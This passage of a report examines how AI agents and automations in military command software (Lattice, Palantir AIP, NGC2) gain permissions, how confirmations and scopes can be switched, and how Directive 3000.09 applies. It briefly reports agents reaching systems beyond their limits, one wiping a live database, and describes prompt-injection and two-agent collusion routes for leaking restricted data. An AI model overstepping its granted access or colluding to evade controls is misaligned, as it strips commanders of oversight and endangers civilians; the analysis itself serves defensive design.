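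This limit is valuable because it applies to every sender. Anduril's guides to tasking explain how a program logs in, but they do not describe a setting that lets it create Investigate tasks while blocking Strike tasks. Such a setting may exist in military deployments. Without one, the receivers' catalogs would determine which tasks the program could trigger.

It is unclear whether an operator can still change a catalog with an override, which replaces data that somebody else published. In July 2025 Anduril's data reference marked the catalog as a field that users could override. That December, its guide for receivers stated that an operator could do so from the screen or through a program, but the version available in November 2026 no longer includes that sentence. Anduril's reference still listed *RemoveEntityOverride* in mid-2026, so the company kept the override functions themselves.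 It may have withdrawn the ability to override catalogs, or it may only have shortened the guide.

The ability to override a task catalog matters most for armed machines. Adding "Strike" to an unarmed drone's catalog would achieve nothing, because the drone has neither the weapon nor the software to carry out the task. But the owner of an armed drone might list only surveillance tasks for one mission, even though its software can also carry out strikes, and an override could put "Strike" back on the list. Anduril's *OverrideEntity* allowed "any authorized user" to override such fields on any entity, with no exception for another unit's assets. A component that could edit the catalog would in effect hold configuration permission, even if an administrator thought of it as a program for correcting labels.

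A task's name doesn't fully describe what a machine will do. An "Investigate" task might make one drone zoom in on a vehicle from 5 kilometers away and another fly directly over it. Organizations can also now publish their own task definitions to suit their equipment and change them later, according to Anduril's *Lattice Schema Registry*. Anyone who approves a list of permitted tasks needs to know how each machine carries them out.

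### Automatic and confirmed actions

The builder of a language-model agent on Palantir's platform chooses whether the agent's Action tool edits data automatically or only after the user confirms. Palantir does not describe such a choice for the Command tool, which starts operations in other Palantir applications.

With confirmation on, the agent might propose changing a drone's assignment from north to south, and the user would accept or decline. With confirmation off, the agent makes the change and the user may read about it afterwards. The drone receives an order only if other software turns the edit into a message to it, for instance through a webhook.

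The agent can call tools one at a time or, in another mode, call several in parallel, including actions. In parallel mode, an agent with automatic edits could reassign five drones before the user had read about the first. If the builder requires confirmation, whoever is using the agent gives it, so a junior analyst may be able to accept an edit without having the authority to move the drone.

Palantir wrote this documentation for its commercial customers. It does not show whether the Pentagon has these tools in its classified deployments, which setting the Pentagon uses, or whether an edit in those deployments can lead to an order to a weapon.

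Weapon systems had similar settings long before language models. In a confirmed mode, the system proposes each shot and waits for the crew to approve it. In an automatic mode, the crew has in effect agreed in advance to any shot that meets the system's criteria, and the system fires once nothing else prevents it. When the Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the system hadn't fired sooner only because the launchers weren't ready, so the order to ready them had the effect of an order to fire. An officer therefore has to know the current mode to know what an order will do, and somebody else may have set that mode hours earlier.

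### From an approved target to the pilot

In May 2026, Palantir representatives described to Janes, a publisher of defense intelligence, a more direct connection between targeting software and weapons than the company's public documentation shows. Rozouvan writes in *Special Report* that parts of the platform behind MSS can be automated so that a person approves a target and the system "connects the firing circuit" from sensor to effector. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

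In one example, the Palantir platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, which calculates how to aim and release a weapon. The message went over Link 16, the encrypted radio network that NATO aircraft, ships and air-defense units use to share tracks and send assignments. According to the representative, the pilot then only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

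Sending the target as a data message means a controller doesn't have to read coordinates over the radio for the pilot to type in. That process is slow, and if either person swaps two digits, the missile may hit the wrong place. A data message avoids that mistake, but it will still deliver coordinates that were wrong from the start.

The pilot is still a check, though a narrower one than the word "confirm" suggests. A pilot may know that friendly troops have moved, or see through the aircraft's camera that the vehicle has left. At a range of 40 kilometers, the pilot may have no view of the target and may know only what the message contains. Suppose the approver at headquarters catches half of all bad targets, and the pilot, using separate evidence, catches half of those that remain. One in four bad targets would then get through. If both rely on the same wrong label, the pilot will catch far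 fewer, and closer to one in two will get through.

The two descriptions that Rozouvan reports may also involve different numbers of people. With the aircraft, one person approves the target and another releases the missile. It is unclear whether "connects the firing circuit" loosely describes the same arrangement or means that the weapon fires after the first approval with no crew involved. The report is based on conversations with a company that sells the system, and the example doesn't identify the aircraft, country or date. The representative called it an automated strike "that works", which could refer to a live shot or to a successful test of the message.

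Rozouvan also learned that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to effectors automatically. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defense work in the United Kingdom, said that a human stays in the loop but the software can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. By Scully's account, the customer decides how much to automate, so readers can't tell much from the product's name about how many people must approve a strike.

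### Sensors, vehicles and fires compared

A program that can send tasks may be able to aim a camera, move a ship or launch a missile, and these actions need different safeguards. The entries below describe typical cases.

| | Aim a sensor | Move a vehicle | Order fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until it takes effect | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Seconds to more than an hour |
| Can the sender reverse it? | Yes, but not the observations missed meanwhile | Usually, at a cost in time and fuel | Until launch; afterwards only with some missiles |
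| Direct harm if wrong | Usually none | Collision, loss of the vehicle, or a border crossing | Deaths and destruction |
| Checks at the receiving end | Often only the device's software | Software limits, and a crew if there is one | Pilot, gun crew or operator, and the weapon's safeties |

The surveillance drone belongs in the first two columns, because it has to fly south to see the vehicle. At 120 kilometers an hour, the flight takes 20 minutes. If an officer notices after five minutes that the order was a mistake, and the drone accepts the cancellation and a new order, it can be back ten minutes after it left. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 kilometers away lands after roughly a minute, so an officer who needs five minutes to notice a mistake can't stop it. The important comparison is between the time people need to notice an error and the time until the effect becomes irreversible.

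Militaries already automate some of the work in the first two columns. In the 2024 US exercise Integrated Battle Problem 24.1, more than 100 operators in different places used Lattice to plan and run missions. They automated orders that changed the position, speed and sensor coverage of uncrewed vehicles as the situation developed, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems Simultaneously Coordinated with Command and Control Software* (2024). Anduril also launched its Altius drones from uncrewed boats beyond the operators' line of sight. The mission covered every step from "find" to "assess", but the operators recovered all the Altius drones, so none served as a one-way weapon. The account gives no figures for mistaken or rejected orders.

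A request for artillery fire traditionally passes through several people before the guns fire. An observer sends the target's location and description to a fire direction center. The center decides how to attack the target, calculates the guns' settings and sends them to the crews, who load and fire.

The Army wants to automate the first part. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a set of briefing slides, describes drones and ground robots that would identify targets and pass the data to the Army's artillery software for "immediate prosecution" by a unit's own guns and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they dive into a target. One development team, aligned with the 4th Infantry Division, is responsible for "Automated Call-for-Fire". The slides set out goals and do not show that any unit fires this way today.

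An automated call for fire could remove the observer, who is often the only person involved who can see the target, while leaving the fire direction center and the gun crews in place. The center can check whether friendly troops are too close and whether the ammunition suits the job, and the gun crew can check the settings and refuse an order that is obviously wrong. But neither can tell a launcher from a water tanker 20 kilometers away unless somebody sends them an image. A loitering munition may have no gun crew.

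Weapon safeties help even less with a mistaken target. A typical fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, arms only after the weapon has traveled a safe distance from the launcher, which protects the crew from an early explosion. The fuze has no information about who is in the tanker, so it will work as designed against it.

Defense against small drones leaves an operator the least time to intervene. Defense Advancement's *New Fire Control Framework Supports Evolving Counter-UAS Demands* describes IBCS-M, a program intended to let one operator handle several threats at once by combining sensor data and automating fire control. Anduril demonstrated Lattice for counter-drone defense in a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Grounds in Arizona. If ten drones approach at 100 kilometers an hour and the sensors detect them 3 kilometers away, the operator has about 108 seconds before they arrive,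 or about 11 seconds per drone.

Automation is easier to justify here than against a truck in a valley, because waiting may get the defenders killed. The risk also depends on the effector. A jammer used against the wrong drone may make it land or crash, and the operator can switch the jammer off. A missile fired at a misidentified aircraft could kill its crew, as the Patriots did. An administrator could reasonably let a program start the jammer automatically but require a person to confirm a missile launch, even though both weapons count as effectors and may use the same tasking interface.

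### The valley nobody is watching

The order to the surveillance drone harms nobody directly, but it affects which targets the staff can consider later, because they can nominate only what a sensor has found.

Before it left for the south, the drone was watching a shed in the northern valley where a launcher was hidden, and the family living next door. The drone will be away for three hours. In that time, the launcher could drive 90 kilometers, and its track may expire. The family could also have guests. If the staff approve a strike on the shed while the drone is away, they will have to rely on earlier images or wait for it to return.

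In the south, the drone finds the vehicle and several others. Some of its detections enter the shared picture as possible launchers, and the ranking software puts them on the list. By evening the staff have four candidate targets in the southern valley and none in the north. The commander can examine all four carefully and reject any of them, but nobody at that meeting chose which valley the drone would search.

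The imbalance can become permanent if a program sends the drone each morning to the valley with the most sightings so far. Suppose each valley holds five launchers and the drone finds three a day wherever it looks. After one day in the south, the record shows three sightings there and none in the north, so the program sends the drone south again. After a week the count is 21 to 0, even though both valleys hold the same number of launchers. A planner who sees only the totals would conclude that the enemy had left the north.

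Human staffs can make this mistake too. They often have more surveillance requests than drones, and a commander may keep asking for more views of a place where something has already turned up. There is also a strong case for letting programs redirect sensors. A closer look is the best way to correct a doubtful label, and the sooner it happens, the less likely an error is to spread. If a second drone had taken a clear picture of the water tanker in the earlier example, the tanker might never have reached the target list. Requiring an officer to approve every camera movement would slow these corrections and take time from more important approvals.

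If the drone was idle, a program can send it south with little risk. If it was checking for civilians near a building that the staff intended to strike, somebody should at least know that the check has stopped. The software could pause the strike request until the drone returns or another sensor takes its place. It could also divide the number of sightings in each valley by the hours of observation there. If the south had 21 sightings in, say, 70 hours, its rate would be 0.3 an hour. No rate can be calculated for the north, which had no hours of observation, so the map should mark it as unobserved rather than empty.

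## Whose permissions does an AI agent use, and who can change them?

Before an agent can send out a surveillance drone, the software checks whether the account the agent is using has permission to give that order. The account may belong to the officer at the keyboard, to a colleague who set up the agent, or to the agent itself. The choice of account affects what the agent can access and whose name investigators will later find in the log.

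### Inherited rights, a separate account or a narrow set

In the simplest arrangement, the agent inherits the rights of the user who calls it. If a captain may read reports on both valleys and task four drones, the agent can do the same and no more. The captain can't use the agent to see other people's secrets, but the agent has far more rights than most requests need. If the captain asks for a summary of one report, and the builder has given the agent a tool for moving drones, a misleading passage in that report could lead the agent to move one.

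Some agents run when no user has called them, so they need rights from a source other than a caller. Palantir's Automate runs actions and functions whenever a set condition is met, and uses the rights of the automation's owner. According to Palantir's *Permissions*, the software checks whether the owner belongs to the groups that may perform the action, and the audit log names the owner as the person who did it. If a major's automation reassigns a drone while the major is on leave, the log may therefore name the major as the person who reassigned it. The entry correctly shows whose rights the automation used, but the major was not involved at the time.

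The word "scope" in Automate could also mislead an administrator into thinking that it limits what an automation can read or change. Palantir recommends making automations "project-scoped", but according to its *Automation history visibility and scope*, this setting mainly determines who can see the record of past runs, and the automation still reads and writes with all of its owner's access. In "user-scoped" mode, only the owner can see what the automation did, so the major's colleagues may have to wait until the end of June to find out.

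Giving the agent its own account avoids some of this. The agent keeps working when its builder leaves, and the log records its actions under a program's name instead of an off-duty officer's. Palantir's *Third-party application ownership* explains how an administrator creates such an account, which comes with an ID and a secret that works like a password. Sharing one account among several automations is convenient, but the account then needs every right that any of them needs. If five automations share an account and each has to task a different pair of drones, the account needs rights over all ten, so each automation can task eight drones it has no need for.

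Under Palantir's instructions, the administrator also starts with an "unscoped" application, which adds no limits of its own to the account's rights. The administrator can narrow it later. But in the forum thread *[SOLVED] Run automations as a 3rd-party user with restricted scope*, a customer reported that narrowing it caused a permission error the next time somebody updated the automation. The account owned the automation but no longer had the rights to edit it. The thread's title suggests that someone found a solution, but administrators who have seen tighter limits break a working system may leave the next one unscoped.

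The most careful option is to give the agent a narrow set of rights for one job. Palantir's *Scoped permissions* describes the company's trial version of this. When a developer creates an agent from Palantir's template, the platform issues and manages the agent's credentials. The agent's code contains no password or access token, so nobody can leak one by sharing the code. Two settings limit what the agent can reach: the ontology (Palantir's term for an organization's model of its objects and the actions on them) that the developer selects when publishing the agent, and any restrictions on the underlying application.

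The developer determines how narrow this scope is. An ontology could cover one drone unit or a whole headquarters. If it covered a headquarters, the application restrictions would have to provide nearly all the limits. The scope also restricts which data and actions an agent may use, but not why it may use them. An agent with permission to reassign a drone can do so whether the drone is idle or checking a building for civilians.

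### The confused deputy

A program with broad permissions may use them for someone who has fewer. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, a name the programmer Norm Hardy gave it in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept its usage statistics. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and it overwrote the company's billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, and the compiler had no way to tell which of its permissions to use for whom.

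A staff assistant can make the same mistake with information. Suppose a headquarters gives its assistant an account that can read the entire no-strike list, so that it can warn about every protected building. The entry for one clinic includes a note that an intelligence source works there. A planner from an allied army, who isn't cleared to read that entry, asks why the assistant objects to a strike on the clinic's street. The assistant's answer includes the note. A simple permission check would not have stopped this, because the planner was allowed to ask and the assistant was allowed to read the list.

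Hiding the notes would help, but yes-or-no answers also reveal information. If one of 1,000 buildings has a restricted entry, and the assistant will say whether a given group includes that building, ten questions are enough to find it. Each answer halves the number of candidates, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

If the assistant inherits the planner's rights, it can no longer see the clinic's entry, so it may report that there is nothing protected on the street. This makes the source safer but leaves the patients at risk, which is a worse problem than the secrecy problem it solves. A better design would have a small function check the whole list with full rights but return only "refer this target to a cleared officer". That reply still reveals a little, though the planner would learn about as much anyway when somebody refused the strike. The headquarters should therefore log the questions and limit how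 many a user can ask.

The confused deputy problem can also affect actions. An automation in Automate can start when a new object appears in a set, such as a track labeled as a launcher, and then act with its owner's rights. If the automation moves drones, a contractor who may publish tracks but may not move drones could move one by publishing the right track. Often the owner intends this, but it becomes a problem if the owner never considered who else can publish tracks or what else can cause one to appear. For example, an enemy with no account could trigger the automation by parking a decoy where a detector will wrongly label it as a launcher.

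In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI agents. According to TechInformed, they warned that someone with few rights could manipulate a trusted agent into doing what that person could not do directly. The action runs under the agent's identity, so the log may look normal. The agencies also advised organizations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

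The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, co-published the guidance. Eight weeks later, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents prepare options for commanders. The guidance covers IT systems in general and may not bind a targeting program, but it's hard to see how preparing targeting options could count as low-risk.

The usual remedy is to check more than the agent's own account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorized. A strict system allows an action only if it falls within the permissions of the agent's account, the person asking and the current job. For example, if the account can move ten drones, the captain making the request can move four of those, and the job covers one of the four, the agent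 can move only that one. A system that checks only the account would let it move all ten.

### Raising an agent's level without changing its job

All these limits are settings, and anyone with configuration permission can change them. This is the most important permission for agents because its holder can switch a component from recommending to tasking, and everyone else would see no difference in the component or its work.

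An assistant might schedule surveillance drones. With the action set to manual, it drafts an assignment, and an officer corrects the details if necessary and confirms it. With the action set to automatic, the assistant acts on its standing instructions and what the user has typed, according to a forum reply to AryanThadani02 in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*. If the action also sends a message to a program that controls the drone, changing this one setting from manual to automatic gives the assistant task permission.

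Other changes can have similar effects, as these invented examples show.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the action from manual to automatic | The assistant drafts a drone's assignment | It makes the assignment, and a message may reach the drone |
| Add a second valley to the assistant's scope | It can read reports on the north | It can read both, and reveal both |
| Add its account to the group that approves targets | It can move a target up to the approval stage | It can approve the target |
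| Remove an approval stage for one type of target | An officer has to accept each launcher | Launchers go straight to execution |

Only the first two changes involve the assistant's own settings. An administrator might add its account to the group while fixing an unrelated error, and the last change is to the workflow, which the assistant's builder may never look at. After any of the four changes, the assistant has the same name and screen and is still described as a scheduling tool.

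An agent's abilities can also change without any change to its permission settings. Agents on Palantir's platform can call functions, which are small programs that other people maintain, and by default they use the latest version. If someone updates a function that calculates flight times so that it also books the flight, every agent that calls it could start booking flights, provided the credentials the agent runs with allow that. A builder can prevent this by choosing a fixed version, as Palantir explains in its guide to agent tools, but the agent will then also miss corrections.

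An automation that runs with its owner's rights gains or loses permissions whenever its owner does. If a major sets one up in March and in July joins the group that approves strikes, the automation can then perform any action in its settings that requires membership of that group. A step that had been failing for months may start to succeed.

Palantir sensibly requires anyone who edits an automation's condition or effects to become its owner, and the automation then runs with that person's rights. This prevents a lieutenant from rewriting a major's automation and keeping the major's access. But if an administrator with access to everything corrects a typo in the condition, the automation runs with the administrator's rights. When a service account owns the automation, editing it requires the account's ID and secret, so anyone who has both and can access the automation can change it.

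Somebody has to hold configuration permission, because software breaks and people move between units. During an attack, a headquarters may also need to switch an action to automatic because the officers who used to confirm it are dead or out of contact. The rules could let one administrator lower an agent's permission level at once, but require a second person and a notice on every user's screen to raise it. This would slow down some urgent changes, but an officer who expects to confirm each order would find out when the agent no longer needs that confirmation.

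### The Army memo of September 2025

Such controls do little if the underlying platform doesn't enforce permissions. The prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) didn't, according to an internal memo signed on September 5, 2025, by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

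The memo described three main problems. Any authorized user could open all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. The platform kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party software that the Army had not assessed. One application had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three more had over 200 each that still needed review. Automatic scans often flag harmless code, so the larger numbers may overstate the danger. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably get in and stay undetected. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes a complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

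On a platform like this, it would hardly matter which of the three ways a developer chose to give an agent rights. If every user has access to everything, an agent that inherits a user's rights does too. A narrow scope would help only if the platform enforced it on programs even though it didn't enforce clearances on people. Without a log, nobody could find out whether a user or an agent had opened a file.

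Soldiers also used the prototype in a live-fire exercise in Colorado, firing 26 missions with howitzers, according to an article Anduril published on September 30.

The companies and the Army responded differently when the memo became public in early October. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This does not necessarily contradict the memo, because its specific vulnerability counts were for third-party applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had quickly put mitigations in place (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). He told Stone that many issues took only days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

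Anduril had a fair point, since the prototype was only a few months old and early security reviews are meant to find such problems. But Garciga's count covered flaws in applications and didn't show that the platform could now stop users from reading files above their clearance, a harder problem to fix. Later that month Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said the service was introducing attribute-based access control, which tests each request separately. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that he also asked, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" and how to tag and label the data. The method depends on those labels because a rule about secret files can't protect one that nobody has marked as secret.

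### NGC2 after the 2026 tests

Army evaluators reported progress in every layer of NGC2 after an exercise in January and February 2026, but left a review of its vulnerabilities to later events, according to *Army Modernization* (Government Accountability Office, 2026). In May, the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 under cyber and electronic attacks modeled on real threats, the U.S. Army reported. In July, about 10,000 of the division's soldiers took it to the Mojave Desert for a ten-day exercise.

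By then, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who runs the Army's command-and-control modernization, said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) also reports that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. That is an improvement on a platform where the Army couldn't see what users were doing. However, a single case can't show how many problems the tools miss, and isolating a healthy artillery application during a battle would hinder the Army's own forces.

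The officials in Axios' account talked mostly about the security of the software. They did not say whether a user can still open everything, or whether the system now logs what each user and agent does. Those two problems were the memo's first findings, and they matter most for agents. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, described one change to the login process. Soldiers in moving vehicles had to keep typing long passwords in combat gloves, so the vendors redesigned the tablets to let them log in once, with other security checks running in the background. The change is reasonable, but a tablet that stays logged in also keeps the soldier's rights available to any assistant that inherits them.

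Much of the trouble in July was unrelated to permissions. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that equipment overheated and lost its connection, and that some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), which announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force.

The expansion has started. In October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, beginning with I Corps in the Pacific. III Armored Corps in Texas had already begun to receive the basic layers (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). It hopes to equip 11 divisions and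 four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but the Government Accountability Office found no detailed schedule for doing so. Every added unit and application brings more accounts whose permissions somebody has to decide.

### Granted and effective permissions

An agent's granted permissions are those listed in its settings, while its effective permissions cover everything it can do, including through other programs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) both describe tests in which AI agents reached systems outside their intended limits. Neither case involved military command software, but both show that granted and effective permissions can differ.

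In command software, two agents can together leak restricted information even if every setting works as designed. Suppose one agent can read the restricted no-strike entries but can't send messages, and another can message allied headquarters but can't read the entries. If the first can leave a note in a shared file that the second reads, a clinic's entry can reach an ally who isn't cleared for it. Reviewers who check agents one at a time won't find this route, because each agent looks safe on its own. With 200 agents there are 19,900 pairs to consider, and some routes will involve three or more agents.

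To find an agent's effective permissions, a headquarters would have to trace each thing the agent can change to whatever reads that change, and continue until the chain ends or reaches a sensor, vehicle or weapon. It could also try forbidden requests in an exercise, such as asking the scheduling assistant to approve a target, and see which ones succeed. The results would be out of date as soon as someone edited a shared function or gave an account a new role.

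Pentagon offices are letting their staff build agents. The intelligence security official who told Washington Technology that tracking each agent's performance was a major challenge also thought, in the reporter's paraphrase, that governing all of them would be nearly impossible, though the official described an atmosphere of enthusiasm. In the same article, Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, mentioned a business whose agent had wiped a live database. In Pashkov's view, the danger comes from a confident agent with no limits, no log and no person responsible for its decisions.

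The official is probably right if governing agents means that a central office must understand and review every one. Limiting them may be easier. A headquarters could issue accounts only to agents with a named owner and an end date, and it could use the task catalogs of its drones and weapons to restrict what any sender can order. An unregistered agent would then have no account of its own, but it could still use the permissions of whoever started it.

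## Which military rules apply to each level of permission?

A headquarters can give an agent an account that sends orders to weapons, but no account setting authorizes the agent to attack. In the US military, the authority to attack starts with the president and the secretary of defense. It passes through the combatant commands to the joint force commander running an operation, and then to the commanders of the air, land and sea forces, who may delegate some of it.

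### How commanders delegate engagement authority

Commanders usually delegate authority with conditions, which they set out in orders and rules of engagement. The conditions may limit the kind of target, the area, the weapon or the expected harm to civilians. Suppose a division commander may approve strikes on launchers in the northern valley if the staff expect no civilian deaths. The commander could approve a strike on a launcher on an empty road, but would have to send a request to strike one in a shed beside a family's house up to the joint force commander, even if the division's software shows an "approve" button for both.

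Software can copy these conditions. An attribute-based rule could disable the button whenever the civilian estimate is above zero, but someone has to keep the rule current. If the joint force commander withdraws the delegation by radio at 2 p.m. and an administrator updates the software at 5 p.m., the division's officers can still approve strikes in the software for three hours after losing the authority to order them.

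A commander who delegates authority stays responsible for how subordinates use it. This arrangement is hard to apply to AI components because it assigns duties to people. The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. It has no provision for a program to hold engagement authority of its own. An agent that sends a fires order must therefore act for a commander, who may be neither the person who started the agent nor the owner of its account.

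### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". A commander might exercise judgment by approving every shot, or by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The directive doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, or require one, though many people believe it does.

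Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank isn't. If an officer picks out three launchers on a road and a munition attacks those three, the munition is semi-autonomous. If the officer tells it to attack any launcher it finds in the valley before midnight, the munition is autonomous, even though a person gave the order in both cases.

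The definitions depend partly on what a weapon can do and partly on what its makers intend. A drone that can choose its own targets but has that mode switched off might meet both definitions. The directive deals with this by requiring senior review for weapons that have both kinds of mode, whichever mode is on.

Three officials have to approve an autonomous weapon in a senior review before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have to approve it again before the military fields it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon can keep an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and that it stops or asks for input if it can't. A substantial change to the weapon's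 algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, the largest group being purely semi-autonomous weapons. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they target equipment to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A similar exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles, and another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would probably include jamming a drone. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably not need senior review, even though that mode contributed to the deadly error of April 2003. The directive's rules on testing and training would still apply to it.

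The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and its guidelines in cases of "urgent military need" if one of four senior officials asks. The human-judgment standard, the testing rules and the general duty to conduct a legal review are in other parts of the directive, so the waiver clause, as worded, leaves them in place. The clause sets no time limit.

### Four components under the definitions

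The directive regulates weapon systems and has no categories for read, recommend or task permission. How it applies to an AI component depends on what the component is connected to.

| Component | Does the directive apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that labels launchers | Not on its own | Building it into a missile that attacks whatever it labels |
| Program that ranks targets | Not on its own | Passing its first choice to a weapon without an operator's decision |
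| Agent that retasks surveillance drones | No, because the drones are unarmed | Arming the drones |
| Agent that sends fires orders | Yes, if it chooses the target and the weapon then fires without an operator | A gun crew or an unguided shell |

The rules are easiest to apply to a detector. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a program that draws boxes on satellite images, no matter how accurate the program is. A detector inside a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets without making the weapon autonomous, as long as an operator selects the target. Rules on classified information and intelligence sharing still limit what a detector may read and who may receive its findings.

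For the ranking program, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", but only if the operator keeps control over the decision to select. A lawyer could argue that an officer who clicks "accept" has selected the target. Another could reply that the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and that a program which reduces 1,000 tracks to one has done most of the identifying. The directive doesn't settle the argument because it sets no minimum time or amount of information for the operator's choice. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this choice can be nominal.

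The directive excludes unarmed platforms, even fully autonomous ones, so an agent can redirect unarmed drones without coming under it. If the agent sent away the drone that was watching the family beside the shed, the directive would not require anyone to review that decision. An agent redirecting an armed drone would be steering a weapon system, but not an autonomous one if an operator still had to select each target. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an agent that launched a cyberattack.

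Fires orders are harder to classify. If an officer selects a launcher and the agent only formats and sends the order, the arrangement is semi-autonomous. If the agent picks the launcher and orders a loitering munition to strike, and no person intervenes, the agent and the munition together select and engage a target. On a natural reading, that combination is an autonomous weapon system, and it needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The review covers autonomous weapons made by modifying existing ones, so it applies even if the munition was semi-autonomous before someone connected the agent.

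Now suppose the agent selects the launcher as the target and orders a howitzer crew 20 kilometers away to fire on it. The crew loads and fires the gun, so an operator has intervened and the system doesn't clearly count as autonomous. But it doesn't fit the definition of semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the launcher, unless carrying out the order counts as selecting it. If the crew fires ordinary shells, the directive's exclusion of unguided munitions may also apply. The directive was written around a weapon and its operator, but here a program chooses the target and people fire the gun. The law of war and the rules of engagement would still bind everyone involved.

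The rules partly cover configuration permission, though not by that name. Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody modifies an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without the required approval. An administrator could therefore need approval from three senior officials before turning off confirmation for an armed drone. The setting may appear in the command software as a workflow option, giving the administrator no reason to think of it as a change to a weapon.

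### Is the Maven Smart System a weapon?

General Christopher Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps while it developed its use of MSS, answered "absolutely". Palantir and the Pentagon maintain that MSS isn't a weapon.

Directive 3000.09 uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system: a combination of one or more weapons with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency. MSS contains no missile or gun, so it isn't a weapon system on its own. But it could be the "related equipment" in a combination that includes an aircraft and its missiles. Donahue's answer makes practical sense, because a corps with MSS can attack far more targets than one with the same guns but no MSS.

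The weapon label matters because designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must make the interface show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and retest the software after changes. An officer using MSS would benefit from all of these requirements, and Minab is a good argument for auditable data sources. Retesting would also slow development of a product that the corps and its contractors revised every 90 days. The Pentagon could apply the same requirements to MSS as a matter of policy without calling it a weapon.

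The official position also makes it unclear who the operator is. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. If MSS isn't a weapon system, approving targets in it may not make an officer an operator. The operator would then be the pilot or gunner who receives the order, often without a view of the target. A broader reading would treat the whole chain from approval to weapon as one system, which would make the approving officer an operator but also make MSS part of a weapon system. The more directly MSS connects to weapons, as in the trials Palantir described to Janes, the stronger the case for the broader reading.

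### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The following month, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons." Tan favored updating the existing definitions over replacing them. The howitzer example supports at least an update, since the existing categories work well for a single munition but badly for a network of programs and crews.

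The Pentagon reportedly began a 90-day review of the directive in 2026. It does not appear to have announced the result, and the January 2023 version seems to be the latest public text. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees of any changes to the directive within 30 days.

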